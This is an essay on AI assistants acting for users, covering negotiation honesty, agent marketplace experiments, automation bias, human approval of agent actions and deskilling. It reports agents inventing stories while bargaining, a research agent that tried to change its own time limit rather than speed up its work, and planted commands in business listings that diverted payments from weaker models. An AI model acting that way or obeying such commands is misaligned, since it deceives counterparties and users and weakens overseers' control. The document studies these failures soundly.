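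OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. Users may well leave a shop whose assistant obviously hides rivals' goods, but they are much less likely to leave over a loss they cannot see. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity. But the Model Spec covers only the model's behaviour, so it does not settle what a company may display beside an answer.

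In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should only consider. The other party to a negotiation belongs to the second group, even if another copy of Claude represents them. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation".

This division is clear when Mara's assistant haggles with a stranger, but less so in an airline's support chat. Anthropic treats both the deployer and the user as principals, and gives the deployer more trust. A support assistant built on Claude would therefore act for both the airline and Mara in the same conversation, although the airline gains if she takes the voucher and she gains if she gets the refund.

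### A bluff about the lowest price

Suppose Mara wants a used bicycle, and the seller's assistant runs on Claude. The seller has told it privately that he would accept as little as $60, his reserve price. Mara's assistant asks the seller's assistant for the lowest price he would take.

The seller's assistant can honestly ask for $95, point out that the tyres are new if they are, or decline to answer. It need not reveal that he would accept $60, because that would give away his bargaining position. If it writes that he can't go below $85, it makes a false statement meant to be believed, which by the usual definition would be lying if a person did it.

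Many negotiators would defend bluffing. Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) compared business to poker, where players expect bluffs and nobody thinks worse of those who make them. In its comments on lawyers' duty of truthfulness, the American Bar Association similarly notes that, by convention, people do not ordinarily treat a claim about what settlement a party would accept as a statement of material fact.

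The poker defence works best between people who know the convention, and Mara's assistant may take the sentence at face value. Even between experts, a bluff makes money only by changing what the other side believes. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest with the other party and holds it to what it calls high standards of honesty, so its rule is best read as forbidding the bluff. The seller can honestly hold out for $85 by deciding that he really won't sell for less today and letting his assistant say so.

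To keep its limit private, an assistant has to decline every time it is asked. If it reveals its limit when the limit is high and declines when it is low, the other side can infer from a refusal that the limit is low.

The seller can lose money if Mara's assistant bluffs and his does not. But loyalty has never required an agent to lie, and a reputation for honesty has some value in bargaining. If Mara's side knows that his assistant does not lie, it will believe a true statement that another buyer has offered $80. To know this, Mara's side needs a way to check what kind of assistant it is dealing with, and the credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose could provide one.

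Copies of Claude have made different kinds of false statements in real negotiations with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one employee told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent pleaded poverty, complained of holes in its boots and bargained a folding bicycle down from $75 to $65. Hardly anyone would have believed the claim about the boots. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. That story was easy to believe, so it was a clearer failure of honesty, even if nobody lost money by it.

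### Experiments with software that trades and shops

For Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each in December 2025. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents acting for the employees then traded in the company's messaging system without consulting them. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

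Anthropic ran four such markets at the same time, three of them only for research. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which model they had.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. The same buyer bought one broken bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the models may also have differed in which deals they found, which could exaggerate the effect on prices.

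The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Averages near the middle could hide unfairness in both directions, but other answers also showed no clear difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The trial was too small to rule out that some of them sensed the difference.

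Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices aggressive sellers had asked. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions do affect how their agents perform. If the choice of model matters more than the instructions, a user cannot make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain aggressively.

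In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. They used 50 real products and five buyer budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the estimated wholesale cost, which only the seller knew. To measure the effect of unequal skill, they compared 39 deals that every pairing of models had completed.

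A weak model buying from a strong one (DeepSeek-R1) paid 1% to 2% more than the strong model did. When a weak model sold to the strong one, the price was 7% to 14% lower. Zhu and colleagues call the second gap lost earnings, but they calculated it from the price, and the loss of profit may be much greater. A seller who paid $80 for an item and gets $90.50 instead of $100 loses 9.5% of the price but nearly half of the profit. The averages also depend heavily on expensive property, so they are a poor guide to small purchases.

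Some buyers in the same experiment revealed their budgets despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then based their offers on those budgets, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. A human agent who told a car dealer what her client could afford would breach her duty of confidence. Buyers with small budgets also got discounts that were up to nearly nine percentage points larger. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount. Still, users would do well to tell an assistant what they hope to pay as well as the most they can pay.

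*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which software represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes or building services, with features such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The researchers measured how much customers gained by subtracting the price of each purchase from its value, which counted only if the purchase met every requirement.

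The strongest models came close to the best possible result when a perfect search system gave them the three best matches. They did worse with ordinary search, and worse still when it returned longer lists. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

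The models also took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. This doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but a business that knows about this can spend money on answering quickly instead of lowering its prices. Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or hid commands to the customer's software in their descriptions. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden commands often diverted all the payments made by weaker models such as GPT-4o.

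Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. Mistakes also explain the losses in the other two experiments, because none of the three gave a supplier a stake in the outcome. The experiments are therefore good evidence that differences in competence cost users money, but they don't show how commissions or advertising affect an assistant's choices. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But the gap between the best model and the cheapest could persist even if both improve.

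### A loss the buyer cannot see

Return to the bicycle. The seller would accept $60 and Mara would pay up to $100, so any price in between leaves both better off, and there is a gain of $40 to divide. If the seller's assistant is the stronger one and takes 70% of that gain for him, the price is

$60 + 0.7 × ($100 − $60) = $88.

The seller gains $28 and Mara gains $12. Two equally strong assistants might have agreed on $80, which would have gained each side $20, so her weaker assistant has cost her $8. If she makes 50 purchases like this in a year, she loses $400.

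Mara knows only that she paid $88 for something she would have bought at $100, and she is pleased. To judge how well her assistant bargained, she would need to know the lowest price the seller would have accepted, which the sale price does not reveal. If he would have accepted $76, the $88 price split the gain evenly. If he would have accepted no less than $88, her assistant won her the entire gain. The seller has no reason to tell her the truth, even afterwards. This may be why the employees with weaker agents thought their deals were fair.

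Disloyalty would be just as hard to see, and it might leave Mara no worse off than incompetence would. Suppose a stronger assistant would get her the bicycle for $80, but its deployer secretly adds $5 for itself. Mara then pays $85, $3 less than with the loyal but weaker assistant. She might reasonably choose the stronger one if she knew about the $5. But because the charge is secret, she can't object if the deployer raises it to $10.

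Market prices and negotiation records could expose such losses. If similar bicycles usually sell for about $80, Mara can see that $88 is high. This comparison works well for standard goods but badly for a one-off second-hand item. A record of the negotiation would show whether her assistant revealed her $100 limit or accepted the first offer, but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

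Comparing many sales is more reliable. Suppose the prices of these bicycles vary with a standard deviation of $20 for reasons unrelated to the assistants. In a single sale, an $8 difference can't be distinguished from that variation. But if two assistants each buy 100 bicycles, the standard error of the difference between their average prices is 20 × √(2/100), or about $2.83. An $8 gap is nearly three times that. Mara won't buy 100 bicycles, but a consumer organisation could collect prices from 100 users. Project Deal found its hidden losses in a similar way, by having different models trade the same items in parallel markets.

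Such a comparison shows that one assistant does worse than another, but not whether the cause is weakness or disloyalty. To find the cause, an auditor would have to give the same assistant the same requests with and without the commission and check whether its choices change. Outsiders can do this only if the supplier lets them switch the commission off, or a regulator requires the supplier to let them.

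## Why people stop checking what software does

Mara approved the terms on her phone without reading them, though they included a waiver of her refund. Even a loyal and skilful assistant makes mistakes, and the makers of personal agents rely on users to catch the serious ones on approval screens like hers. Whether this works depends on how people behave when a machine is usually right. Psychologists have studied this behaviour for decades, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently with language models.

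### Complacency, automation bias and sensible trust

People who check software less than they used to may be making a good decision. Suppose Mara's assistant copies appointments from her email into her calendar and gets one in 500 wrong. Checking an entry takes her 20 seconds, so checking 500 takes nearly three hours, while a wrong entry usually means ten lost minutes and an apology. She is right to stop checking them all. But if one of the entries is a visa appointment that she couldn't rebook for three months, she should check that one. Complacency means checking a system less than the likelihood and seriousness of its errors warrant, so Mara would be complacent if she skipped the visa entry, but not if she skipped the other 499.

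Someone with automation bias follows a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. This can happen even to someone who checks carefully. If Mara reads "Thursday" in the email, sees "Tuesday" in her calendar and decides that the software must have information about a change, she shows automation bias without being complacent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both problems by how people divide their limited attention.

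A missed error does not prove that someone was complacent, because a person who sensibly checks one item in ten will miss some errors too. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) and wanted researchers to compare how often people check with how often they should. Few experiments do so, so most show that people miss errors but not that they checked less than they should have.

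Trusting the software sometimes clearly improves results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3%), and its errors misled pathologists in only 12. Using the model multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Pathologists who ignored it would have avoided those 12 errors but lost a much larger gain in accuracy.

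### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is so difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could, often because they thought human operators were unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, and had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

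Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. They can also make the operator keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are.

The operator may also be unable to judge what he sees. A company installs an automatic controller because the controller makes better or faster decisions than he does, then asks him to check those decisions. If the controller weighs more factors than he can follow, he can check only whether the results look acceptable. Taking over is even harder, because he needs practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and he loses both while the machine does the work. Bainbridge's last irony was that the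 most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Mara is in a similar position when her assistant compares sixty flights in a few seconds and shows her one. She can see that the flight looks acceptable, but not whether a better one existed. Unlike a plant operator, who may have only minutes to prevent an accident, she often has time to check, because many of an assistant's actions can wait. A message to a client, for example, can stay in a drafts folder until someone can review it in the morning.

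### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people monitor a fairly reliable machine in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots did three simulated cockpit tasks. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. If the system missed a fault, they had to fix it themselves. The system caught the same proportion of faults throughout for some volunteers, and switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others.

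After about twenty minutes, the volunteers with the constant system detected about a third of its failures, while those with the variable system detected about four in five. But when the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks in a second experiment, people detected nearly all the failures with either system. The volunteers could watch the gauges, but they moved their attention to the jobs that seemed to need it more. This is discouraging for software assistants, because people usually delegate a task in order to do something else.

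Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

On six occasions, the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Missing an event because the software did not announce it is an error of omission. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time on six other occasions when the gauges contradicted it.

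Mara would make an error of omission if she never claimed the cash refund because her assistant never mentioned it. Accepting the voucher on the assistant's recommendation, with the waiver in front of her, is closer to an error of commission. An approval screen can at best prevent errors of commission, because it can't show her what the software has overlooked.

Both experiments used volunteers who had little training and faced no consequences for mistakes, and the automation failed far more often than real aircraft systems do. Later studies of doctors address the problem with the volunteers, but not the unrealistic failure rate.

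### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

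*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate a model's answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

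Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. It was probably about twice as large on the three flawed cases, because the score also covers three cases where both groups had good advice. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether those given bad advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

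Other researchers have found smaller effects. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to move people's answers closer to the model's wrong ones.

These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong and measured how people handled them. The lung pathology trial used a model that was wrong 2.3% of the time, so a reader who followed every error would have gone wrong only that often. Estimating the harm from a real product requires both its error rate and the rate at which people follow its errors. People may well follow errors more often as the errors become rarer.

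### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from giving a tool a defined task, such as using a calculator to do a sum. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

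A third of the participants solved the puzzles alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

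The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. It is also debatable whether "surrender" is the right word. If the chatbot is right for a fraction *r* of the puzzles, the expected score with access to it is

31.5 + 39.5*r*,

which is higher than 45.8 whenever *r* is above about 36%. Most people who have used ChatGPT would expect it to be right much more often than that. Deferring to it over a puzzle with nothing at stake is arguably a sensible way to save effort.

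The participants' confidence is harder to defend. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Performance improved, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy, so the effect doesn't occur only because people don't care about the result.

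In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of tasks from 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. The participants said they had thought critically in about 60% of the examples. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do the task. These are people's own reports, and checking less could also be a cause of confidence in the AI, because someone who rarely checks will find few errors.

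### What users of a coding agent do

The best evidence on how people supervise agents in ordinary use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission before each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

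Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But it doesn't show that they catch the errors that matter. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder work.

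In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people check what software asks to do. Suppose a programmer receives 200 requests in a week, two of them harmful. If she reads them all carefully and rejects only the harmful ones, she approves 99%. If she approves 97%, she rejects six, which might include both harmful requests or neither. Measuring how well she checks requires knowing which requests were harmful.

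A comparison within the same product is slightly more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan may give them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous requests, which an approval rate alone can't show. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

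The testers had no work of their own to lose, so people with real projects may be more careful. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Unless the firm chose the moment of the test at random, the late group may have contained more careless people.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic concludes that automated review does at least as well as people on every measure it tested. Anthropic made this check the default from 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

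The claim about automated review comes from Anthropic, which designed the comparison, sells the product and benefits when its agent can work for longer without stopping. It compared its automated check with inattentive people, which is a realistic but low standard. Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

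### How many requests to show

A person may catch more harmful requests if she sees fewer requests overall. We can compare three arrangements for the programmer with 200 requests a week, two of them harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests she sees | Share she catches | Harmful requests missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, while alert | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| All 200, once worn down | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
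| The 20 riskiest, while alert | 1.8 | 80% | 0.56 |

In the last arrangement, software ranks the requests by risk, and she reads only the top 20, which include 90% of the harmful ones. On average, she never sees 0.2 harmful requests and misses 0.36, or a fifth, of the 1.8 she reads, for a total of 0.56 missed. She does slightly worse than a reader who stays alert through all 200, but much better than a tired one.

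The ranking doesn't have to be very good. If the 20 requests she sees include a proportion *s* of the harmful requests, she misses 2 − 1.6*s* harmful requests a week, which is less than 1.4 as long as *s* is above 37.5%. Twenty requests chosen at random would include only 10% of the harmful ones, and she would miss 1.84.

The ranking helps only if her attention recovers. If she still catches only 30% of the harmful requests she sees, she misses 1.46 of them, slightly more than before. There is some reason to expect a recovery, because people find rare things harder to spot. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 30% of them when only 1% of the images contained one, and 16% when 10% did. The ranking raises the share of harmful requests from 1% to 9%. But reading commands is a different task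 from searching images, so the same improvement might not occur.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. That reliability should be established in tests with known errors, because a long record of approvals from a tired programmer would be very weak evidence of it.

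### What oversight requires

Oversight is a person's ability to understand, judge and stop or correct what software does. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues list four things an overseer needs: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Mara met the first two conditions when her phone showed the voucher, because she could have refused it and the terms were on the screen. But she was tired, hurried and eager to be finished with the problem, so she lacked much of the self-control and intention the job required. A clearer screen would have improved her access to the facts, which was already adequate.

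On longer tasks, the main difficulty becomes finding out what the software did. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of researchers who tested AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people can usefully intervene only if they know what a system can do, can observe what it is doing and can control it. The paper describes a research agent built by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results might never have found out.

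Passi and Singh also think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, as Bainbridge would have predicted. They object to companies that make users the main safeguard without giving them the means to oversee the agents, and that may then leave users to take the blame.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains its models, approvals from tired users will reward confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, and such plans will make the next user even less careful.

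Their paper is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that this loop operates in a product. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions within a plan already under way, which is much more demanding. The usage data from Claude Code suggest that programmers adapt to some extent, by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. It is unknown whether they catch more errors that way.

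### When the law requires a person in the loop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an assistant that rebooks flights would not normally be covered.

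These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The results for trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggest that awareness is a weak protection. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply every control it lists to people who hardly ever use them.

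Ben Green had already criticised this kind of law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts software it would otherwise have had to reject. A reviewer who catches 14 of every 100 errors does some good if the agency would have used the system anyway, but if the agency got permission only by promising the review, the other 86 errors are a result of that promise.

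Green would still have people oversee algorithms, but he wants an agency to justify using one, and to provide evidence that its overseers can do the job, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is roughly the kind of evidence he wants, although he would presumably prefer that someone other than the supplier collect it.

### Remedies and their results

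Training, the most obvious remedy, does not reliably remove automation bias, which persists even among experts, according to research reviewed in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024). The trained doctors in a trial by Qazi and colleagues fit this pattern, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented some errors.

Explanations have disappointed too. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect. Citing published sources can even make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy with a model's help. When the model's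 advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). They seem to have treated the citation as a sign that the answer was right.

Designers can make people think before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this, such as asking people to decide for themselves first or making them wait for the recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the software's answers did, without eliminating it. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them.

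A warning that varies by case has produced a clearer benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the model had been in general tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

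This remedy partly replaces human checking with more software. If all three models make the same mistake as the first, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to question it. Other models may also recognise errors that researchers plant more easily than errors a model makes by itself.

Planted errors can help keep people alert. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing something similar with agents. If an overseer misses a planted error, her employer can give her a break or move her to another task. The employer can also measure how many planted errors she catches, which it can't learn from her approval rate, and planting errors makes bad requests less rare. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results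 to judge staff. Their other proposals include having people regularly work without AI and ensuring that the person who checks the work isn't the one who benefits when it is approved.

Few of these measures suit someone at home. Mara has no colleague to take over when she is tired, and she is both the person who checks and the person who wants the trip settled. But instead of presenting the voucher for approval, her assistant could have asked whether she wanted $400 in cash or a $400 voucher for a future flight, with neither option selected in advance. She would have had to read at least a few words to answer. She might still have tapped the first option, but if the assistant had listed the cash first, she would have kept her refund.

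## Reliance, dependence and the loss of skill

Suppose Mara's assistant improves at handling refunds and gets her cash for every cancelled flight over the next five years, so she never fills in a claim form. Then one evening the service is down, the airline's offer expires at midnight, and she no longer remembers what an airline owes her or where to ask for it.

Reliance is the regular use of help, and dependence is reliance that a person can't give up without serious loss. Mara relied on her assistant from the first month, but she became dependent on it only when losing it for an evening could cost her $400. Dependence isn't always bad. People who depend on glasses or insulin are much better off with them, and nobody advises them to practise going without.

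Deskilling is losing an ability, or never developing it, because software does the task instead. Mara once knew how to claim a refund, so she could probably relearn most of the process by spending an hour with the airline's rules. Her nephew, who got his first assistant at fourteen, has never read a fare rule. He would have to learn from scratch, and he may not know that there is anything to learn.

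People can also keep an ability but stop wanting to use it. Mara could still write her grandmother a long letter, but after years of approving drafts written by software, she no longer wants to. A writing test would not detect this change. Whether she has lost anything depends on what those letters meant to her.

### Dependence on one supplier

If Mara has only forgotten how to claim refunds, any competent assistant can claim them for her, much as someone who can't do long division can use any calculator. But her supplier also holds five years of her habits, contacts and standing instructions, along with the exceptions to those instructions, and a rival's product would start without any of this.

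The cost of moving to a rival, which economists call a switching cost, gives a supplier some power over its customer. If Mara would need 12 hours to teach a new assistant, and she values an hour at $25, moving costs her $300. Spread over two more years of use, that is $12.50 a month. Her supplier can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before she gains by leaving, and the amount may grow as her history with the assistant grows.

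The user would notice if the supplier raised the price. But the supplier can also change the model so that it writes more curtly, asks for her approval less often or chooses different shops, and she may not connect the results with an update.

Being able to take her records elsewhere would help Mara. European data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, but regulators do not extend this right to what a company has inferred from it. Those inferences, such as that she will pay extra to avoid a dawn flight, may be the most useful part. Mara can partly protect herself by keeping her standing instructions in a document of her own that any assistant can read.

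A programmer who could do all her work by hand may still depend on the supplier that holds her project's history, and someone who can't write code may change suppliers every month. But keeping a skill makes a person less dependent on a supplier, because she can leave and do the job herself.

### Experienced doctors after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. They compared examinations done without the software in the three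 months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The fall also remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

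Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their skill declined and the software only partly made up for it, but a change in the patients would produce the same pattern. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

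A trial with more examinations found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's final rate was about the same as its first.

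The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. If so, it was closer to the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described than to a lost skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully on a day without boxes, but recover the habit of careful searching later.

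The two teams also counted different things. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mostly small growths that the Norwegian team would not have counted.

The result for the less experienced Norwegians is not entirely reassuring either. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and doctors in training might have improved anyway. Their flat result could therefore mean that the software prevented some learning, or they may already have reached a plateau. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much.

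### People who learn with AI

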